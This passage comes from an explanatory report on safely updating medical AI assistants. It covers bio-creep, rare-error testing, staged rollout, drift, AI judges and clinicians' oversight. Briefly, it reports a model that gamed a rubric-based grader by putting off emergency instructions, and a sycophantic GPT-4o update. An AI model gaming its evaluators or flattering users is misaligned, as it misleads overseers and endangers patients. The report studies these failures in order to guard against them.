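Each of the ten updates stays within the margin, but by the end the assistant gives twice as many wrong answers as it did at first. Comparing each update with the original version would have revealed the drop in accuracy by the third update.

Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. *A victim of its own progress* describes how it can arise when a trial shows that drug B is not inferior to drug A, and a later trial shows the same for drug C against drug B. It proposes basing the margin partly on the original trials of drug A against placebo.

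Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated bio-creep. Their test allowed a proposed model to score up to 5 points lower than the version it was compared with on sensitivity (the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags) and on specificity. An imaginary company kept proposing models that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. When each proposal was compared only with the latest approved version, both measures fell from about 79% to 72%. When each was compared with the original, they stayed at about 78%.

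Comparing proposals only with the original also has a flaw, because a proposal can lose most of the earlier gains and still pass. In another simulation, where the original scored only about 70%, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The final version scored 75%, compared with 80% when each proposal had to match its predecessor.

The researchers therefore required a new version to be acceptable against every version approved so far. They also limited bad approvals to an average of at most 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses part of this allowance until it leaves the window. This prevented bio-creep in the simulations but slowed progress. When the proposed updates were large improvements, sensitivity averaged 75% over the period, compared with 77% when each new version was compared only with its predecessor.

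The guarantee holds only if the patients and the source of data stay the same. When the researchers let the versions' relative merits change over time, their policy approved updates that were only temporarily better, and sensitivity ended at 63%, compared with 77% if the original had been left alone. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) took up this problem, because patients and practice change. Feng, Emerson and Simon also concluded that their approach could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggested that experts re-examine the product every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

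Something like bio-creep also appears in tests on real brain scans. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of rules and software for deciding whether to release a retrained model. In one experiment, a model outlined tumours, and the researchers scored the overlap with experts' outlines from 0 to 1, always on the same test patients. The seventh version scored 0.742. The next five, trained on a growing share of scans from another group of patients, scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698. AEGIS rejected all five because it allowed no loss against the last released version. With a tolerance of slightly more than 0.019, it would have accepted all five, because each accepted version would have become the standard for the next.

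Rejecting the later models may not have been right, however, because they scored 0.90 or more on the new batches of scans and may have suited the newer patients well. A fixed test set catches creep, but it also penalises a model for adapting to a real change in the population. A manufacturer also needs a current test set and a rule, written in advance, for what to do when the two sets give conflicting results.

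### Rare errors need thousands of cases

A test of average accuracy can miss a rare but fatal error. For such errors, statisticians use the rule of three: if reviewers find no serious error in *n* cases, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

The rule follows from the chance of finding no serious errors in *n* independent cases. If each case has probability *p* of a serious error, that chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) and falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, a manufacturer therefore needs about 3,000 judged cases with no serious errors. If reviewers find one among those 3,000, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 1 in 630.

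Each update would need 3,000 newly judged cases, which is 250 hours of work at five minutes a case. An assistant that changes every day, rather than twice a year, would therefore need more than 30 clinicians judging cases full time.

Even a test of 3,000 cases may give less assurance of safety than it seems to. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which deals with drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 5% of the patients have kidney failure, the test includes only 150 of them, and finding no serious errors in that group supports an upper bound on their risk of 1 in 50. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a finding of zero depends on how thoroughly reviewers looked for errors. If they overlook half of all serious errors, finding none in 3,000 cases supports an upper bound of 1 in 500.

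The process argument can therefore support updates only as fast as evidence about them accumulates. A manufacturer can update faster if it can show that most of the old evidence still applies, for example because the update changes only the wording of notes while a separate, unchanged program limits the doses.

### Using the same test again

To save work, the manufacturer can run every version on the same 3,000 patients and ask clinicians to judge only the answers that have changed. If an update changes 5% of the answers, the clinicians have 150 cases to judge.

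But a test set becomes less reliable once its results influence the next version. Suppose version 4 gets 12 cases wrong, engineers correct those 12, and version 5 passes. Version 5 may be better with similar patients or only with those 12. Engineers who never see the cases can cause the same problem by testing many versions. If 50 useless changes each have an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 92% chance that at least one will pass.

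Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who exploits repeated testing on the same data. Four of the paper's six authors worked at the FDA. The simulation started with the best possible model, so every change would make it worse, and let the developer test 50 changes on the same 100 cases. The developer kept pushing the model in whatever direction had last passed. With no correction for reuse, the process approved at least one inferior version in 75% of runs. By the end, the test indicated an improvement of at least 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the model had actually got worse by 0.025 on average.

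Under their remedy, the developer learns only whether each version passed, and all the tests share one error budget. Because a pass and a fail can lead the developer to different next updates, 15 updates create 32,767 possible tests. The simplest correction splits the budget equally among them, which makes each test so strict that few good updates pass. The researchers' methods use the budget more efficiently. When a version passes, its share goes to later tests. The calculation also allows for the similarity between successive versions, and in one method the developer writes down beforehand how it would normally update the model.

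In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 mostly beneficial updates, the simplest correction approved an average of 2 updates, while the best new method approved 5.5. The new methods also did better, by a smaller margin, on real intensive care records, where the task was to predict dangerously low blood pressure.

The methods guarantee that the chance of approving even one unacceptable version stays below a chosen level, 10% in these experiments, even if the developer tries to beat the test. This assumes that the test cases are independent examples of the patients the product will be used for, and that the developer learns only whether each version passed or failed. The second condition is hard to meet in medicine, because if an update fails by overdosing patients with kidney failure, the engineers need to know. Once they have examined the test cases, they can use them to build the next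 version but should no longer use them to decide whether to release it. Manufacturers therefore need a steady supply of new cases.

### Releasing an update in stages

An update that passes its test can still fail on a ward, so a careful manufacturer exposes only a few patients to it at first. Before that, the manufacturer needs to know exactly what it is releasing. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers create a new version for every change to a model, prompt, knowledge base or rule, and identify everything that depends on the changed component before release. This design has not been tried on patients, but its steps are familiar from other software.

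Suppose 200 hospitals use the assistant that suggests doses of the blood thinner enoxaparin, each for 10,000 suggestions a year. The manufacturer starts with shadow running, in which the new version runs in the background while doctors keep using the old one. Reviewers can focus on cases where the two versions disagree. Xu and colleagues would also record how often safety blocks are triggered and whether the necessary data arrive on time. Shadow running does not reveal errors that both versions make or how doctors will respond to the new suggestions.

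Next, the manufacturer switches on the new version in, say, five hospitals. Together they produce about 960 suggestions a week, so it takes about three weeks to reach 3,000. During that time, a faulty update can't affect the other 195 hospitals. The five should include ordinary hospitals as well as enthusiastic ones, because a teaching hospital with a pharmacist on every ward may catch errors that would get through elsewhere. At three weeks a trial, the manufacturer can release about 17 updates a year. It could run several trials at once in the same hospitals, but would then struggle to tell which update had caused a problem.

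Results need to be broken down by patient group, because the average can improve while some patients fare much worse. Suppose 5% of patients have kidney failure. If errors rise from 2% to 6% in that group and fall from 2% to 1.6% in everyone else, the overall rate drops to about 1.8%. But checking many groups produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 64%. A sensible approach is to name the groups at highest risk beforehand and treat an unexpected result in any other group as a reason to collect more data.

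The manufacturer should also write its stopping rules before release, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away bad results. One dangerous overdose that gets past the safety checks may be enough reason to stop. A single bad week means little for more common errors, because reviewers who check 100 suggestions a week and expect 2 errors will find 4 or more about one week in seven by chance.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which statisticians have used to monitor surgeons' results, adds up small departures from what is expected. If there are normally 2 errors a week, the chart could keep a running total that adds each week's number of errors minus 3, never goes below zero, and signals a problem when it reaches 5. At the normal rate, the total keeps returning to zero. If the rate doubles, the total rises by about 1 a week and reaches 5 after about five weeks. A lower threshold would give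 an earlier warning but more false alarms. Risk-adjusted versions also allow for how sick the patients are.

When a stopping rule applies, the manufacturer rolls back to the previous version. It must restore the instructions, memory, reference library and thresholds as well as the model, since any of these may have caused the fault. It can't do this if the foundation model's supplier has retired the old version. Rolling back the assistant's memory may erase useful notes along with harmful ones, and wrong statements will remain in signed records, where the next version could learn the same error from them. The manufacturer should rehearse a rollback before it needs one. OpenAI took about 24 hours to withdraw its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which is a long time for an assistant that suggests doses, because a rollback can't undo doses that patients have already received.

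### Noticing a slow decline

Rolling back an update works only if the previous version is still safe, but the performance of an unchanged version can drift. Adverse-event reporting, the usual system for reporting harm, is poor at detecting this because it depends on someone noticing that a patient came to harm and suspecting the device. If an assistant's accuracy slips from 90% to 88%, a doctor who consults it ten times a day gets an average of 1.2 errors a day instead of 1. No single error looks new, so the decline gives nobody a specific event to report.

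*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's database of adverse event reports. According to Afdideh and colleagues, the study covered 943 adverse events involving 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023, and found the reporting system insufficient for assessing the devices' safety. Drift can't be reported there because it isn't an adverse event. Babic and colleagues want regulators to either broaden what people report or move beyond reports.

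Someone has to look for drift deliberately. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (2026), by a group of experts hosted by Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, distinguishes three kinds of drift. For a model that predicts sepsis, covariate drift might mean that patients are older than before, and target drift might mean that sepsis has become more common. Concept drift is a change in the link between patients' characteristics and sepsis, for instance because a new treatment makes the same vital signs less dangerous. The group recommends considering how fast and how severe the drift is before choosing a response, which may be recalibration or retraining.

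Covariate drift is the easiest kind of drift to detect because software can compare incoming data with older data without waiting for outcomes. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* describes how the manufacturer of a program that detects diabetic eye disease could regularly compare live images with those from its clinical validation. A difference doesn't prove that the program is doing worse, and concept drift can make the program unsafe even when the images look the same.

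AEGIS combines such a check with performance tests. In each round, it assesses whether the new version is fit for release and, separately, whether the version in use is still safe. Its creators tried it on a sepsis model over 11 rounds and deliberately changed or damaged the data in several of them.

| Round | Data | Sensitivity of new version | Decision on new version | Alarm about version in use |
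|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original hospital | 72.3% | Approve | No |
| 6 | New batch from a second hospital | 80.9% | Approve with extra monitoring | No |
| 7 | Second hospital's data mixed into training | 70.2% | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 patients with extremely distorted values | 69.7% | Approve | Yes |
| 10 | 25,000 patients with corrupted data | 42.8% | Reject | Yes |

Round 7 shows why a fixed reference is useful. Sensitivity was above the 66% minimum but 2.1 points below the original, exceeding the allowed drop of 1.5 points, so the system called for a clinician. In round 10, the new version was unusable and the one in service was failing too. Neither releasing the update nor rolling back would be safe in that case, so the hospital would need a plan for working without the assistant.

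The approval in round 8 is harder to defend, because AEGIS accepted the update even though sensitivity was lower than in round 7. Afdideh and colleagues report that simpler rules, without the separate alarm, would also have sent this version to clinical review. They see the approval as a strength, because the old version was failing and the hospital needed a replacement. But a drop in sensitivity that is too large in ordinary circumstances is still too large in an emergency, and a clinician ought to decide whether to accept it.

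The engineered rounds show only that the rules work as written. A more informative experiment compared batches of real patients from the two hospitals. With 100 patients per batch, the drift score was always higher for the second hospital than for the first, but it never reached the level that triggers a response. With 200 patients it reached that level 11% of the time, and with 500 or more it always did. A small hospital might need months to collect 500 suitable patients.

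There were no false alarms in 100 batches from the original hospital. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3%, and perhaps more because the batches overlapped. The score can't detect concept drift. Because it assesses each measurement separately, it also misses changes in the relationships between them. All the thresholds are illustrative.

### AI judges can change too

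Judging thousands of cases for every update takes more clinicians than most companies can find, so many now use a language model instead. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) define an AI judge as a model that grades another system's output against stated criteria. They see the need for AI judges, since one company's software drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week. But they argue that a judge becomes part of the treatment once its scores decide which version doctors use.

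Judges are bad at noticing omissions. In a study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, eight judge designs did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with one fact removed, though they were good at spotting added or altered facts. Such a judge might well pass a note that omits the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns.

A judge can agree with clinicians on most notes and still miss many of the unsafe ones. Suppose it reviews 100 notes, passing 5 that are unsafe and failing 5 that are safe. It agrees with the clinicians on the other 90. If 50 of the 100 notes were unsafe, it caught 45 of them, but if only 5 were unsafe, it caught none. In a study of AI advice on treating children, judges passed at least 89% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. A manufacturer should therefore report how many serious errors a judge missed, along with how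 often it agreed with clinicians.

Choosing updates by the judge's scores makes matters worse, because it favours versions whose errors the judge misses. In another study, researchers trained a model to score well on a list of criteria for medical advice. It learned to put off the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to make up the points with additional advice. Its answers became less appropriate when measured against physicians' criteria not used in training. Even without retraining, a team that tries 50 prompts and keeps the one with the highest score is also favouring errors the judge misses.

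A judge can also drift, because its supplier may update the model behind it or someone may reword its instructions. In an audit of three commercial note-writing products, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that saw such a jump in its monthly report would probably conclude that the assistant had got worse.

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend telling the two apart by having the judge regularly regrade a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already labelled. If the grades change, the judge has changed. Because old notes can't test the judge on new kinds of patient, clinicians should also grade a random sample of recent notes without seeing the judge's grades. If they find more and more missing instructions while the judge's scores stay level, the judge is missing a real decline. A CUSUM chart of disagreements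 between clinicians and the judge could warn of this.

For release decisions, the paper proposes comparing the old and new versions directly on sealed cases, using assessors who don't know which version wrote what. It also proposes rolling back an update whose clinical performance falls short, even if the AI judge's scores improve. The paper is an opinion piece, and 19 of its 66 references are preprints. Nobody has shown that the full programme is affordable. But the case for some independent check is strong, and many researchers skip it. In a review of 49 health care studies that used AI judges, 13 had no validation by human experts.

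### Seven versions of one assistant

Canvas Medical, which sells an electronic record system, has published results from testing a series of updates to Hyperscribe (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*). This assistant listens to consultations and turns them into entries in the patient's record, such as diagnoses and prescriptions. Engineers changed it partly in response to doctors' comments, so it learned from use, but each version stayed fixed until the next release.

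Twenty clinicians wrote scoring criteria for 823 cases, 736 of them from real consultations. Each version wrote ten notes per case, and a language model scored them.

| Version | Main change | Median score | A quarter of notes scored below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| 2 | Prompts and safety limits | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| 3 | Format of structured entries | 83.6% | 50.0% |
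| 4 | Separate handling of note sections | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| 5 | Newer foundation models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| 6 | Cheaper models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| 7 | Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

The median falls slightly with each update across the first four versions. Each drop is small enough to be chance and would pass almost any margin, but a long run of them would be bio-creep. The big improvement came with version 5, and Shah and colleagues attribute it mainly to the newer foundation models. The company's own changes to prompts and formats did little to improve these scores.

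Doctors' comments revealed problems that the scores missed. One doctor reported that Hyperscribe had recorded the psychiatric problems of a patient's father as the patient's own. Engineers traced the error to a vague instruction about who was speaking. They rewrote the instruction and switched to better speech recognition, and such complaints then became rare. Other doctors found that they couldn't stop a recording once they had paused it, a fault that no score for a finished note would show. Between September and December 2025, error reports fell from 79% to 30% of comments. That is encouraging, but there were only 107 comments, all from early users who chose to write, and some dissatisfied doctors may have stopped commenting.

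The test has several weaknesses. Canvas used the same cases for all seven versions. It also accepted a clinician's criteria only if the AI scorer, using them, rated the note that the clinician thought best above the one they thought worst. The test therefore excluded differences that the scorer couldn't detect. But the criteria specify what each note should contain, which probably makes omissions easier to catch.

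The 736 real cases came from only 168 patients, so they provide less evidence than 736 independent cases would. Only about 36 of the 823 cases were high-acuity. Even if none of those had contained a serious error, the rule of three would put the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of serious errors for such patients at about 8%. Canvas also paid for the study and employs or contracts several of its authors.

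Repeating the test costs about $3,600 per version, so a company could afford to do it every week. The main expense is preparing new cases with criteria written by clinicians. The clinicians spent 919 hours preparing this set, and would have needed more than 6,000 to prepare a new one for each of the seven versions.

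## Whether clinicians catch the assistant's errors

Some errors will get past any test that a manufacturer can afford, so the safety argument relies on clinicians to notice them. In the enoxaparin example, doctors caught 80% of the wrong doses that reached them, but that figure was invented. A manufacturer that uses such a figure in a safety case needs evidence for it.

### Three kinds of human oversight

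Companies often promise that a human will stay "in the loop", which can mean three quite different arrangements:

- **Approval of each output.** Nothing happens until a clinician agrees. The assistant proposes 80 mg of enoxaparin, and a doctor signs the prescription or changes it.
- **A power to override.** The assistant's action goes ahead unless someone stops it, as when software adjusts an insulin dose overnight and a nurse can cancel the change.
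- **Supervision of the system.** A pharmacist or committee reviews error rates, complaints and a sample of outputs, and can restrict the assistant or switch it off.

A doctor who approves each dose can stop a single wrong one before it reaches the patient but, working alone, is unlikely to notice a slow rise in errors. A committee reviewing pooled records can detect the rise, but only after some patients have received the wrong doses. The power to override the assistant doesn't help when it fails to alert anyone, as when sepsis software has raised its own threshold and no alarm sounds for the nurse.

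An assistant that learns from use therefore needs supervision as a system, even if a doctor signs every output. Hospitals have little guidance on how to do this. *Who moved my scan?* (Raz, Inbar and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU's AI Act requires deployers to oversee high-risk medical AI but doesn't make clear how to oversee a system that keeps learning.

### What a reviewer needs

A clinician's approval is a safeguard only if they have enough time and independent information, know where the assistant tends to fail, and feel free to disagree.

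Consultations are short in most clinics. At Penda Health, a chain of Kenyan primary care clinics, the median is 11 minutes. A doctor can check a dose against the patient's weight in that time, but can't check a summary against the 300-page record it was drawn from.

Independent information matters because a reviewer who relies on the same source as the assistant will make the same mistakes. A doctor who has just weighed the patient can spot a dose based on pounds instead of kilograms, but one who reads only the assistant's summary can't. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites research that traces the benefit of pairing people with AI to differences in what each knows and can do. Suppose an assistant is wrong in 10% of cases and a doctor working alone in 20%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only 2% of cases, so the doctor could catch most of the assistant's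 errors. If the doctor errs in every case where the assistant does, perhaps because both trust the same misleading note, the doctor will catch none of the assistant's errors.

Clinicians learn an assistant's weaknesses mostly by using it. Raz and colleagues describe physicians acting as the "AI's QA testers", who work out where a tool is good enough and where it raises too many alerts.

How freely clinicians can disagree with the assistant depends on their employer. A junior doctor may accept a dose they doubt if the hospital makes them explain every departure from the software's advice, or if they expect to be blamed should the patient get worse after they override it.

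### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test of whether doctors catch a chatbot's errors, a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

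Doctors with the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Using the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. The flawed advice also had errors in half the cases, far more than a usable product would make, which could have made the doctors more suspicious than they would be on a ward, where most of the advice is right.

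Showing sources does not ensure that clinicians catch the assistant's errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. First, 46 doctors each answered 16 questions alone. After seeing the assistant's answer and judging whether its sources supported it, they could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

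In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the assistant was wrong. The doctors kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%). When they thought a source supported the assistant, they gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Doctors who were already unsure may have been more inclined to see support in a source, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

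Explaining the AI's advice to clinicians has also helped less than hoped. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect.

Pathologists did much better in a randomised trial of software that reads lung tissue. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. The pathologists' accuracy fell in 32 readings, and they had adopted the software's mistake in only 12 of these. One possible reason is that pathologists can judge the tissue themselves, without a description from the software. The software also made these errors itself, whereas the Pakistani trial used errors chosen by its designers.

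In the Kenyan safety review, clinicians ignored 42% of the potentially harmful recommendations. This figure, the dermatologists' 65% and the pathologists' result measure different things, but they vary enough that a manufacturer can't rely on someone else's study to estimate how often clinicians will catch its assistant's errors. It has to measure that rate with its own product, its own users and realistic errors.

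Clinicians also reject good advice. *AI Consilium* summarises three randomised trials, published between 2024 and 2026, in which doctors worked with a language model. Access to the model improved the doctors' performance in two trials, but doctors with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in any of them. If the doctors had only removed the model's errors, they should have done better than the model alone. Medical Economics describes a likely reason, algorithm aversion, which is a tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even when told that it is more accurate than one's own judgement, and which is strongest in highly trained experts. The trials measured average scores, so they do not show whether doctors are still useful as a check on rare, dangerous errors.

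Psychologists distinguish automation bias from complacency, a general tendency to rely on automation. Parasuraman and Manzey's influential 2010 review, cited by *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), explained both by the limits of human attention. If they are right, a warning to "check all outputs carefully" will do little to help a doctor whose attention is already fully occupied.

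### AI Consult in Kenya

With Penda Health's AI Consult, the clinician decides first and the software then looks for mistakes, which reverses the usual order. Clinicians have therefore already formed their own view when they see its advice. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the record in the background as the clinician fills it in. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert interrupts clinicians until they acknowledge it, but they can still leave their decision unchanged.

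*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports on the tool's introduction at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians at each clinic to receive it. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

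In the first month, clinicians who saw red alerts left the problem unresolved almost as often as colleagues who never saw them. Penda judged the alerts generally sound and tried to change its clinicians' habits. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, managers praised those who used the tool well, and each clinician learned how their rate of unresolved red alerts ranked against their peers'.

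| | First month | After active support began |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Reduction in treatment errors | 4.3% | 12.7% |
| Visits left with a red alert, clinicians with the tool | 35–40% | 20% |
| Visits left with a red alert, clinicians without it | 35–40% | 40% |

Coaching probably explains part of the improvement, but the study can't isolate its effect. Penda also sped up the software, which had been too slow to be useful, and adjusted its prompts and alert thresholds. Clinicians had also had more practice by then. The margins of error for the two periods overlap, so the size of the improvement is uncertain too. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

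The physicians also rated written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than it improves care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

A trial designed to measure patients' outcomes began four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate favoured the tool but was compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. Reviewers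 again rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans as better with the tool. A large benefit to patients is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible.

This time, clinicians had no additional incentives to follow the advice. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 cases. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, and in 701 of those the clinician had followed the advice only partly or not at all. Clinicians at these clinics failed to fully follow good advice much more often than they followed bad advice.

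Penda's rankings dealt with the common problem but could make clinicians more likely to accept mistaken alerts. A clinician who rightly rejects a mistaken red alert gets a worse score than one who follows it. If the assistant also learned from accepted suggestions, pressure to accept them would corrupt its training data too. A hospital could avoid this by having a panel review a sample of disagreements, as the trial did, and scoring clinicians on whether their decisions were justified.

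### Loss of skill

Clinicians can't catch an assistant's errors if they lose the skill to do the task themselves. The best-known evidence is a Polish study of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). Four centres had introduced software that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the study compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software, some in the three months before its introduction and the rest in the three months after. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

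The study did not assign doctors or periods at random, so a change in season, patient mix or workload could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, according to Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds* reports that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the software. That is also below the original 28.4%, which suggests that something besides dependence on AI was lowering detection.

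*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) notes that doctors in the Polish study were still using the software for other patients. The paper reports a trial in which 13 Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. For experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group showed a statistically significant loss of skill.

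In the Norwegian study, experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after the AI period than before it, with a range from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish study estimated a 31% drop, though it counted different growths. The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against a lasting loss that large, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The software hadn't helped Norway's experienced doctors, so they may never have come to depend on it.

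An assistant can also teach clinicians to avoid some mistakes before it points them out. At Penda, the share of visits in which the software's *first* verdict was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, but stayed at 45–50% among the others. AI Consult corrects clinicians after they have tried, whereas colonoscopy software marks suspicious spots while the doctor is still looking, and this difference may affect skill. A hospital can check its own assistant's effect by having clinicians do some cases unaided and tracking the results. It needs clinicians who can work unaided anyway, for when an update fails and no safe version is available.

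### When an update makes users' knowledge wrong

Even when doctors have the time and skill to review an assistant's work and have learned where it fails, an update can make what they learned false. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced this problem with the example of a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The program is 95% accurate, and after a year a doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor continues to trust it for them.

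The researchers tested the idea with a game. Online workers judged whether objects on a screen were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could instead pay to have the answer computed, which left them with no gain for that round. Always accepting the advice would earn nothing on average, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. To make money, players had to learn when Marvin was wrong, for example whenever the object was a blue square.

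After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, the remaining errors fell within the old pattern. Marvin might now fail only on *small* blue squares, for example. These players' scores improved. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects that it used to get right. These players scored lower than those whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

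The same thing can happen with enoxaparin. In this invented example, an assistant suggests doses for 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have kidney failure. Doctors know that version 1 often gets doses wrong for kidney patients, so they check those doses carefully and catch 90% of the errors. They trust the other doses and catch only 10% of the errors there. They keep the same habits when version 2 arrives.

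| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses among 200 kidney patients | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong doses among 800 other patients | 10 | 20 |
| Accuracy of the assistant alone | 95% | 97% |
| Wrong doses that doctors catch | 37 | 11 |
| Wrong doses that reach patients | 13 | 19 |
| Accuracy of assistant and doctors together | 98.7% | 98.1% |

Version 2 makes 30 fewer errors among kidney patients, but doctors were already catching 27 of those. It makes 10 more errors among the other patients, and doctors miss 9 of them, so 6 more errors go uncaught overall. The update would still pass an ordinary test, because overall accuracy improves and the error rate among the other patients rises only from 1.25% to 2.5%, within the test's allowed increase of 2 percentage points. If no doctor reviewed the doses, version 2 would be safer.

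The game is weak evidence about hospitals because its players weren't experts, Marvin's errors followed a simple rule, and players found out immediately whether they had been right. Doctors may know much less about where their assistant fails. If so, an update would make less of their knowledge outdated, but their review would also have caught fewer errors before the update.

### Notices, retraining and compatibility tests

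The easiest remedy is to tell users what has changed. In the example, a notice that version 2 is "more accurate" would do harm because it would encourage doctors to be less vigilant. Telling them that errors are now twice as common in patients without kidney failure would be useful. But the manufacturer can announce only the changes it has found, and Bansal and colleagues warn that it is often impossible to summarise the differences between two models in terms people understand. Frequent notices also go unread. If an assistant learns separately in each hospital, one notice won't suit them all, and a doctor who works at two hospitals may have the wrong expectations at both.

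Retraining users takes more of their time. The Pakistani trial suggests that general lessons about AI are not enough, since its doctors had taken a 20-hour course. A short practice session might work better. Doctors would review cases that include the new version's typical errors and learn immediately which ones they missed. The manufacturer would also learn from the results what share of errors its users catch. Such sessions are feasible for two releases a year but not for weekly ones.

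A compatibility test looks for the problem before release. The manufacturer runs both versions on the same cases and calculates

compatibility score = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right.

A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples, then used ordinary retraining on 5,000 examples to produce replacements. The replacements were more accurate but scored only 0.40 to 0.76 across three prediction tasks, one of which was predicting deaths in hospital.

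An update can be dangerous even if it scores high. In the enoxaparin example, version 2 scores 940 ÷ 950, or 0.99, if its only new errors are the 10 among patients without kidney failure. The manufacturer therefore needs to examine how serious the new errors are and whether they occur where doctors have stopped checking. The surest test is to have doctors who are used to the old version work through simulated cases with both versions, and count the errors they miss.

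Developers can also train for compatibility. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for errors on cases that the old model got right:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right.

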